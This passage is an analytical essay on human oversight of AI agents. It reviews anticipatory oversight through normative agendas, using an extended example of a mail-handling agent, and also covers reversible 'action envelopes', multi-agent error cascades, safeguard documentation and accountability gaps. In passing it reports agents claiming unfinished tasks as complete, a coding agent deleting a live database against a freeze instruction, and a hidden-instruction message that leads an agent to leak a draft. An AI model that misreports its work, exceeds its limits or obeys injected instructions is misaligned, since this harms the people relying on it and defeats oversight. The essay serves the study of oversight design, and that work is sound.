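- **Limited competence.** Each overseer has a narrow mandate, so that nobody accumulates too much power.
- **Accountability in law.** People can challenge the organisation in court.
- **Transparency.** The organisation discloses how its oversight works, how it performed in tests and whether it relies on AI.

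Most of these measures suit a fast system because they govern the people who set and watch its limits, and none requires anyone to see each decision. Some have drawbacks. When an analyst rotates out after a year, the team loses her knowledge of the filter. Collective decisions help less when everyone shares the same bias, and the EDPS cites a study indicating that they may fail in organisations whose norms are biased. Laux does not claim that his proposal would make AI systems free of risk.

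### A person who can hear an objection

Someone could accept most of Green's evidence and still want a named person to answer for each decision. Green reports several reasons for this: people find it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm, automated decisions often leave them without notice or a real chance to object, and some decisions require ethical judgement about an individual's circumstances. A human reviewer could address these concerns even if she were no more accurate than the machine.

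In the example, a customer whose rent payment the filter has blocked can tell an analyst that she moved house last week, which the filter may have had no way of knowing. The analyst can listen, give reasons and release the money. This is a good argument for giving customers access to a person who can change the result. It is a weaker argument for having someone watch payments as they go through, because a reviewer who has half a minute for her case and never hears from her does little for her dignity.

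The bank could also afford to let customers contest blocked payments. If one in ten affected customers objected, it would have 864 cases a day to review. At ten minutes each, this would take 18 analysts.

Green objects that a right to ask for review puts the burden on people who have already suffered the harm. Many do not know about the right or lack the means to use it, and the remedy may come too late. The bank could reduce this problem by telling the customer about the block at once and letting her reach an analyst from the same message. This would not help people who never learn that a program affected them, such as a tenant who did not see a housing ad.

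A named person can also end up taking the blame for others. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a wrong face-recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. The investigators had not chosen the system, and the chief had admitted that it was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The bank would therefore need to name both the analyst who hears the customer's objection to the payment filter and the executive who approved the filter and can change or withdraw it.

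## A proposal: setting an agent's purpose, limits and accountability in advance

A company that names the executive who approved an automated system must still decide what she has to answer for when nobody watched the decision that caused harm. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue on philosophical grounds that someone who delegates work to an AI agent can oversee it by writing down beforehand what it is for, what it may do and when it must ask, and by revising that document as she sees the results. In their view, the delegator then has to answer for what the agent does, even if she made no mistake.

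Baum and Laux, who named this anticipatory mode, distinguish it from ordinary design. A choice counts as oversight only if someone makes it for a particular deployment while the system is in service and can revise it after seeing how the system behaves. A setting that an engineer fixes permanently is part of the design.

### Too many actions to approve, and totals that come too late

The paper's example is an agent that handles mail for the head of a research group. It sorts messages, drafts routine replies, books and declines meetings, and passes on whatever needs her attention, dealing with dozens of items an hour. Suppose it handles 40 an hour for eight hours. Checking all 320 at 30 seconds each would take her two hours and 40 minutes a day. Approval fatigue would make the later checks worth little, and she would have almost no reason to use the agent.

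If she instead looked at the totals once a week, she could discover a problem only after the harm was done. The agent might decline meetings for sensible reasons, such as a full calendar or an unfamiliar sender, but most of the refusals would fall on students because they tend to ask at short notice. Several students could go without supervision before she saw the weekly figures. The agent might also forward an unpublished manuscript six times, each time for a decent reason, and spread confidential work far more widely than she would have allowed.

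This dilemma is less strict than the paper makes it. She could approve only the risky actions and check the totals every evening, when she could still rearrange most of the declined meetings. A better argument for setting the agent's purpose in advance is that she needs a standard for judging those totals. A count of refusals reveals a problem only to someone who has decided that students come before journalists. If she does not decide this before the agent starts work, it will follow the software's defaults.

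### Near and distant reasons

Baum and colleagues take their standard from the theory of meaningful human control, which Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out in 2018. The theory places two conditions on an automated system. The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to change when the relevant human reasons change. If the group leader decides that supervision matters more than publicity but the agent's bookings stay the same, the agent is not tracking her reasons. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and be in a position to bear moral responsibility for it.

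Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later distinguished near reasons, which concern the action at hand, from distant reasons, which include plans, values and the duties of a role. A self-driving car can respond correctly to near reasons when it brakes and merges, yet fail to follow its driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. For the mail agent, a full calendar is a near reason to decline a meeting, and the leader's duty to her students is a distant reason to find the time.

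A human assistant learns the broader reasons behind his work from training and office conversation, and a manager can ask him whether he understands why something matters. Managers can therefore set goals, leave a capable employee alone and judge the results. Training, conversation and questioning do not work reliably for this purpose with an AI agent, so the manager has to write the reasons down.

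The relevant reasons come from her roles as a supervisor, a colleague and an employee bound by confidentiality. They apply even on days when she would rather not see a student. An agent that learned only from her past behaviour might therefore copy her habits and neglect her duties.

### An agenda for the mail agent

Baum and colleagues call the written document a normative agenda and divide its content into four kinds. A short one for the group leader might look like this:

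| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Answer routine mail within a day and keep mornings free for research. Supervising students comes before both. |
| Authorisation boundaries | The agent may book, move or decline meetings of up to an hour. It may send an unpublished manuscript only to the manuscript's authors. It may not agree to deadlines, payments or interviews. |
| Considerations | Students depend on her time and often ask late, so short notice is no reason to refuse them. Unpublished work is confidential. The agent can turn down journalists she does not know. |
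| Escalation triggers | Ask her if a boundary allows something that a consideration counts against, if the agent is about to refuse the same student twice in a month, or if nothing in the agenda fits. |

The agenda has no effect until software makes the agent follow it. Training can shape how the model responds to reasons. Developers can also build a separate check into the agent or put limits around it, such as a mail server that blocks a manuscript from being sent to any address not on its list.

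Suppose on Wednesday afternoon a doctoral student asks for half an hour with the leader at ten on Thursday to discuss a chapter. The calendar shows protected research time, and an agent that followed only the calendar would decline. Under the agenda, supervision comes before research time, short notice does not count against the student, and half an hour is within the limit. The agent books the meeting without asking the leader and records which lines of the agenda it relied on.

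The leader did not foresee the next message. A co-author who has just left the group for a company asks for the latest draft of their manuscript so that she can show it to her new employer. The boundary allows the agent to send her the draft because she is an author, but confidentiality counts against it because her employer would see it too. This conflict triggers an escalation, so the agent holds the draft and asks the leader. The leader agrees to share it if the co-author keeps it to herself, and adds a line to the agenda about requests on behalf of other people.

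The example shows why Baum and colleagues want an agenda to contain reasons as well as rules. A new fact can overturn a previously sound conclusion. They mention a media request that the agent could properly decline, until it emerges that the journalist is also a long-standing collaborator. Nobody could list all such exceptions in advance, but an agent given the reason for a rule has some chance of identifying one.

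That chance may be small. If the co-author does not mention her employer, the agent finds no conflict and sends the draft. Even if she does, the agent has to notice. Baum and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kilov and colleagues, which found that language models did well on prepared ethical cases but struggled to pick out the morally relevant details in noisy text. An agent could therefore miss a remark about a new job in the fourth paragraph of a friendly email.

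### Specification, action and inspection

The leader writes the agenda, the agent acts under it, and she then inspects the record and revises the agenda for the next round. In Sheridan's terms, she plans and teaches beforehand, learns afterwards, and monitors much less in between. The agent may raise a single action with her during the day. She reads the day's record in the evening, looks for patterns every month, and rewrites the agenda when she takes on a new role. She can also test a draft agenda on simulated mail before using it.

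Inspection should uncover priorities she held but had not written down, and choices the agenda left open. It also gives the people affected a chance to object. For example, a student may know that a refused meeting was urgent even though nothing in the record shows it.

Baum and colleagues say the software must meet three requirements for this to work. It must be able to represent reasons and exceptions without reducing them to a flat list of rules. Its records must be brief enough for a person to read and must let them compare the agent's conduct with the agenda, including patterns across many actions. Finally, the leader must be able to change a single line and have it take effect before the next inspection, without retraining the whole model.

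The records must also be accurate. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study that Baum and colleagues cite, researchers attacked live agents to find their weaknesses. Some agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the system showed they had not. The leader should therefore check the mail server's log of what the agent sent, as well as the agent's account.

### Answering without being at fault

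Suppose the leader wrote a sensible agenda and read the records conscientiously, but the agent still leaked a draft in a way nobody had foreseen. On many accounts of responsibility, nobody is responsible for the leak, because the leader neither intended nor foresaw it and had deliberately given up control over individual messages. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

Baum and colleagues close the gap with strict moral answerability, a concept from Kiener's earlier work. Being answerable means owing someone an explanation and a justification. Blame may follow if the answer is inadequate. "Strict" comes from law, where it means that responsibility does not depend on intention, recklessness or negligence.

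The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that a person is answerable for something only if she had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against it, and she has no such opportunity when the harm is unforeseeable. Kiener accepts this condition but replies that she had the opportunity earlier, when she could have taken precautions against that type of harm. The leader could not foresee this particular leak, but she knew that drafts can leak, and the reasons against leaking them were also reasons to set limits on the agent.

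Kiener's reply is convincing when a familiar type of harm happens in an unfamiliar way. It is weaker for a type of harm that nobody had thought of, because the person held to account could hardly have taken precautions against it. Baum and colleagues partly allow for this, since she may answer that her role did not require her to guard against that harm. She may also show that the agenda was right, explain why she could not reasonably have noticed a gap in it, deny that the agent caused the harm, or apologise.

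The people entitled to an answer are those whose interests the agenda was meant to protect, such as a neglected student or a collaborator whose work leaked. They are entitled to it even if nobody can reconstruct why the agent acted as it did. Being entitled to an answer does not mean being entitled to compensation. Baum and colleagues leave liability to a separate inquiry and say only that their account identifies someone a person can press a claim against.

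Their position seems to conflict with that of Sterz and colleagues, who hold that a supervisor is not morally responsible for harm she had no power to prevent. Baum and Langer co-wrote both papers, and the two views are compatible if the relevant power is the power to set the agenda, which a supervisor lacks if her employer hands her a finished one.

### Four failures and who answers for them

The paper sorts failures by the stage at which they arise:

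| Failure | Example with the mail agent | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda leaves out students | The leader |
| Translation | The agenda puts students first, but the software drops the exceptions or still uses last month's version | The provider |
| Compliance | The software holds the right limit, but a message with hidden instructions gets the agent to send a draft anyway | The provider |
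| Inspection | Nobody compares the records with the agenda | The leader if she neglected them, the provider if the software made them unreadable |

More than one party can be fully answerable for the same harm. Baum and colleagues reject the idea that holding the provider more responsible makes the leader less so. They expect cases with too many answerable parties to be more common than cases with too few, and they think deciding the order in which those parties should answer is a manageable problem.

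Establishing which failure occurred may be harder. If the agent refuses a student because a funder's deadline is near, the leader can say that the software misread her priorities, and the provider can say that she stated them vaguely. The paper identifies who answers for each failure but gives no procedure for settling the dispute. A record of which version of the agenda the agent used, and which lines it relied on, would help.

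The EU's AI Act treats a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system as its provider, with a provider's heavier duties. Baum and colleagues leave open whether writing an agenda for an agent could count as such a modification.

### Luck and the appearance of control

Two group leaders could write the same agenda, and only one of them might receive the message from the co-author who does not mention her new employer. Philosophers call it moral luck when a person's moral standing depends on something she does not control, such as whether that message arrives. Baum and colleagues concede that an agenda shifts this luck without removing it. The luck now lies in whether the agenda happened to cover the cases that came up, rather than in whether the agent happened to act well in one case.

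They reply that bad luck does not make a leader at fault. The unlucky leader must answer for the leak, but she can excuse herself if she could not reasonably have anticipated it. They add that anyone who takes on a role accepts some luck. This protects her from unfair blame in principle, but nobody will ask the lucky leader to explain the same gap in her own agenda, so the lucky leader may never repair it.

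They also consider the objection that agendas and inspection records could create an illusion of control. A company could keep immaculate documents that had no effect on its agents, and its executives could sign for them in good faith, as Knight Capital's chief executive signed his certificate. They admit that nothing in the framework prevents this, but argue that its requirements make such an illusion easier to recognise, because an agenda has to give reasons and an inspector has to look at whole sequences of actions.

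The leader could check the tracking condition in a test copy of the mailbox by reversing one line so that journalists come before students. If the agent's bookings stay the same, that line is not controlling them.

### Limiting an agent to actions that people can undo

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a narrower form of advance control for AI systems that write, defend and attack software. An accountable person defines an "action envelope", a class of actions that the machine may take at its own speed. The organisation must be able to reverse each of these actions within a time it can tolerate, and staff audit a sample afterwards. Any other action needs approval first, and the machine may not take it if there is no time to get approval.

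A security program might, for example, block a suspicious source of traffic immediately, as long as the block expires automatically. Only people may change the envelope, accept the remaining risk or decide to retrain a model.

Ghanem illustrates the importance of reversibility with a 2025 incident in which a coding agent deleted a company's live database despite an explicit instruction to freeze changes. The data could be recovered from a stored snapshot. The vendor then separated test data from live data and improved its ability to undo changes.

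The leader can reinstate a declined meeting while the slot is still free, but she cannot recall a draft once someone has read it. An envelope would therefore have stopped the leak that her agenda did not prevent, but she would also have to review every harmless request for a draft. She could reduce these interruptions by having the mail server hold attachments for two hours. Sending a draft would then be reversible, but only if she checked it within that time.

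An envelope is easier to enforce than an agenda because it does not require the agent to understand anyone's values. But because it ignores those values, it would not stop the agent from turning away students all week. The two designs work best together, since the envelope limits the damage from whatever the agenda leaves out.

Ghanem expects that, when there are many actions, auditing a sample of those taken within clear, preset limits catches more errors than asking people to approve each action. He says this hypothesis would be refuted if reviewers kept catching errors at a steady rate as the number of actions rose. The rate fell among Anthropic's paid testers, which supports his concern about approving each action, but that study included no sampled audits and so doesn't show whether auditing catches more errors.

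### From one person to an organisation

Baum and colleagues restrict their account to a single person who supervises one or more agents. It does not cover agents that negotiate with one another, several people who share the supervision, or an institution that sets the agenda itself. It therefore excludes many of the ways companies use agents.

The CASE framework, by Telukunta and colleagues, is meant for such organisations. It applies a discipline to each of four layers: control theory to the single agent, complex systems theory to groups of agents, cybernetics to the people who supervise them, and the engineering of large online services to the whole fleet.

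In the group layer, the main quantity is k, the average number of further errors that one error causes. For example, one mail agent might wrongly note in a shared memory that a draft is public, and other agents might rely on the note. If each further error also causes k more, and k is below 1, a single mistake leads on average to 1/(1 − k) errors in total, including the first. The total is two when k is 0.5 and ten when k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the average total has no limit. The university could keep k low by separating groups of agents and restricting what each may write to the shared memory.

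In the fleet layer, an error budget controls how much freedom the agents have. If an organisation tolerates one violation in 1,000 decisions and its agents make 200,000 decisions a month, the budget is 200 violations a month. As the agents use it up, more of their decisions go to people. This ties autonomy to measured performance, whereas whoever writes an agenda relies on their own judgement. But a simple count gives the same weight to a leaked draft and a badly timed meeting. The budget also sends people more work when the system is performing badly, so they may face many escalations at once.

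Telukunta and colleagues support the framework with three studies of public records. Fifty-one of 62 documented failures of AI agents involved more than one layer. None of 22 software tools fully covered the group layer, and none of 35 companies' deployments showed any safeguard there. Telukunta and colleagues had predicted that more failures would begin in the group and supervision layers, but they classified 52 of the 62 under the single agent. They had also predicted that supervision would be the weakest layer in practice, but the group layer was weakest.

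In the study of failures, language models classified each failure and the lead author settled disagreements. The rule of assigning each failure to the earliest layer that could have stopped it also favoured the single-agent layer. In the study of deployments, a safeguard counted as absent if the company had not published evidence of it. The results suggest where safeguards are missing, but do not show that organisations using CASE have fewer failures. The paper itself calls for independent trials.

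### Writing down each safeguard

Manheim and Homewood offer a form with seven fields for documenting a single safeguard. For the limit on manuscripts, the leader might fill it in like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Method | The mail server blocks unpublished manuscripts unless the recipient is an author |
| Time and type | Ex ante, technical control |
| Risk | Confidential work leaks |
| Human involvement | The leader maintains the list of manuscripts and authors, but does not check single messages |
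| Feasibility conditions | The server can recognise every manuscript file |
| Failure modes | The agent pastes text into a message, someone alters the file, or an author passes it on |
| Review plan | Monthly, and whenever a project begins or an author leaves |

The fields for conditions and failure modes are the most useful because they make the leader consider how the safeguard could fail. If she had thought about authors passing drafts on, she might have anticipated the co-author's request. The form has no separate field for the person accountable if the safeguard fails, but an agenda could include that person's name.

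A completed form does not show that a safeguard is good enough, so Manheim and Homewood want that claim to rest on documentation that is public or that outsiders have reviewed. Without such documentation, they write, nobody can tell a real safeguard from "performative safety-washing".

### Incomplete purposes and harm that accumulates

All these designs depend on people saying in advance what they want, which nobody can do completely. Baum and colleagues agree, because they assume that the same fact can count for an action in one case and against it in another. That makes a full list of rules impossible, so they rely on revision instead.

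In the paper's example, the leader discovers how much supervision matters to her when she sees from the record that the agent has been turning students away. Revision can then help only later students. For any priority she forgot to write down, anticipatory oversight therefore works like the ex post review it was meant to improve on. That is acceptable when early mistakes do little harm. If the first mistake could kill someone, she needs a hard limit that does not depend on her foresight, or she should not delegate the task.

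An agenda can deal with some harm that builds up from small permitted acts, because an escalation trigger can apply to totals. Suppose that in one week the agent receives eight meeting requests from students and 32 from other people, and declines six from each group. It has declined 75 per cent of the students' requests but 19 per cent of the others. A trigger that compares the two rates would alert the leader within a week, as long as she had thought to count students separately.

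Checking one agent against its agenda cannot reveal harm that is spread over several agents. If a student looking for a supervisor writes to 20 group leaders and each one's agent politely declines, every agent may have kept to its agenda. Only someone who looks across the whole university could see that the student has been left without a supervisor.

### People who must answer but lack power

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes people who play a similar role for technology. When a complex system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame despite having had little control over what happened. This protects the system and its makers.

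Strict answerability could reduce this problem, because it applies to whoever set the agenda and to the provider, not only to the person who was at the screen. It could also make the problem worse, because the leader has to answer even when she did nothing wrong, and people who hear her explain a leak may blame her anyway. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that employers and funders may dictate parts of an agenda, and that a supervisor without enough time and support will fail. Their framework therefore depends on good working conditions that it cannot provide. It would be fairer if whoever dictated part of an agenda also had to answer for that part.

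Organisations may have their own reasons for creating oversight roles. In *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* (automated decision-making), Goldenfein asks why laws keep requiring human overseers when, by his account, studies consistently find that overseers do not improve systems' performance. His summary overstates the evidence in Green's review, which included an exception, but the question is still a good one because human oversight has a poor record.

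Goldenfein argues that the law creates three roles for human overseers: "final decision-maker", "system operator" and "supply chain input". Each role gives the overseer a different relationship to the organisation that controls the automation. He argues that organisations use these roles to manage compliance, efficiency and the distribution of liability, so an overseer can be useful to a company even if she prevents no harm.

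Whoever writes an agenda could end up in the same position. A company might give the job to a junior employee who cannot change the agent's purpose, and then present her as the person in charge. The power to refuse or stop the deployment is a better sign of authority than a name on the document.

### When governance becomes an excuse

A company could also use agendas, monitors and audit records to justify releasing an agent whose behaviour it cannot predict. Baum and colleagues' framework forbids this. They argue that a deployer should postpone releasing a high-risk agent if the agent needs anticipatory oversight and its software cannot meet their three requirements. They also think the record of deployed agents suggests that current systems do not meet these requirements in any demanding sense. Their proposal is therefore an argument against many high-risk deployments today, although it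 leaves each deployer to judge its own agent.

Telukunta and colleagues describe how good engineering can add to the danger, because once a company has automated the release of new agents, their number can grow faster than its ability to supervise them. Ten agents form 45 pairs that might affect each other, and 100 agents form 4,950. Telukunta and colleagues would block further deployments whenever supervision falls short. The rule is sensible, but the shortfall is so hard to measure that a company eager to expand can easily claim to comply.

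### What researchers have tested

Most of the evidence concerns the problems that these designs address, not the designs themselves:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Language models can miss morally relevant details in noisy text | Tested by Kilov and colleagues |
| Agents sometimes report unfinished work as complete | Observed in attacks on live agents |
| Failures of AI agents usually involve several layers | Classification of 62 public cases |
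| An agenda prevents more harm than approving actions or auditing totals | Argued only |
| The person who set the agenda must answer even without fault | A moral argument, which no experiment could settle |
| Auditing a sample of reversible actions catches more errors than approving each one | A hypothesis, with indirect support |
| CASE or the documentation form reduces harm | Untested |

Researchers could test the claim about agendas by giving group leaders the same month of mail, with some difficult messages planted in it. Some leaders would write and revise an agenda, others would approve each action, and the rest would review weekly totals. The researchers could then compare the harm done and the time leaders spent under each method.

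A cheaper test could come first, in which ten colleagues read one leader's agenda and say what the agent should do with each of 20 messages. If they often disagreed, the agenda would be too vague to guide an agent, and it would be hard to hold the provider accountable for the agent misreading it.
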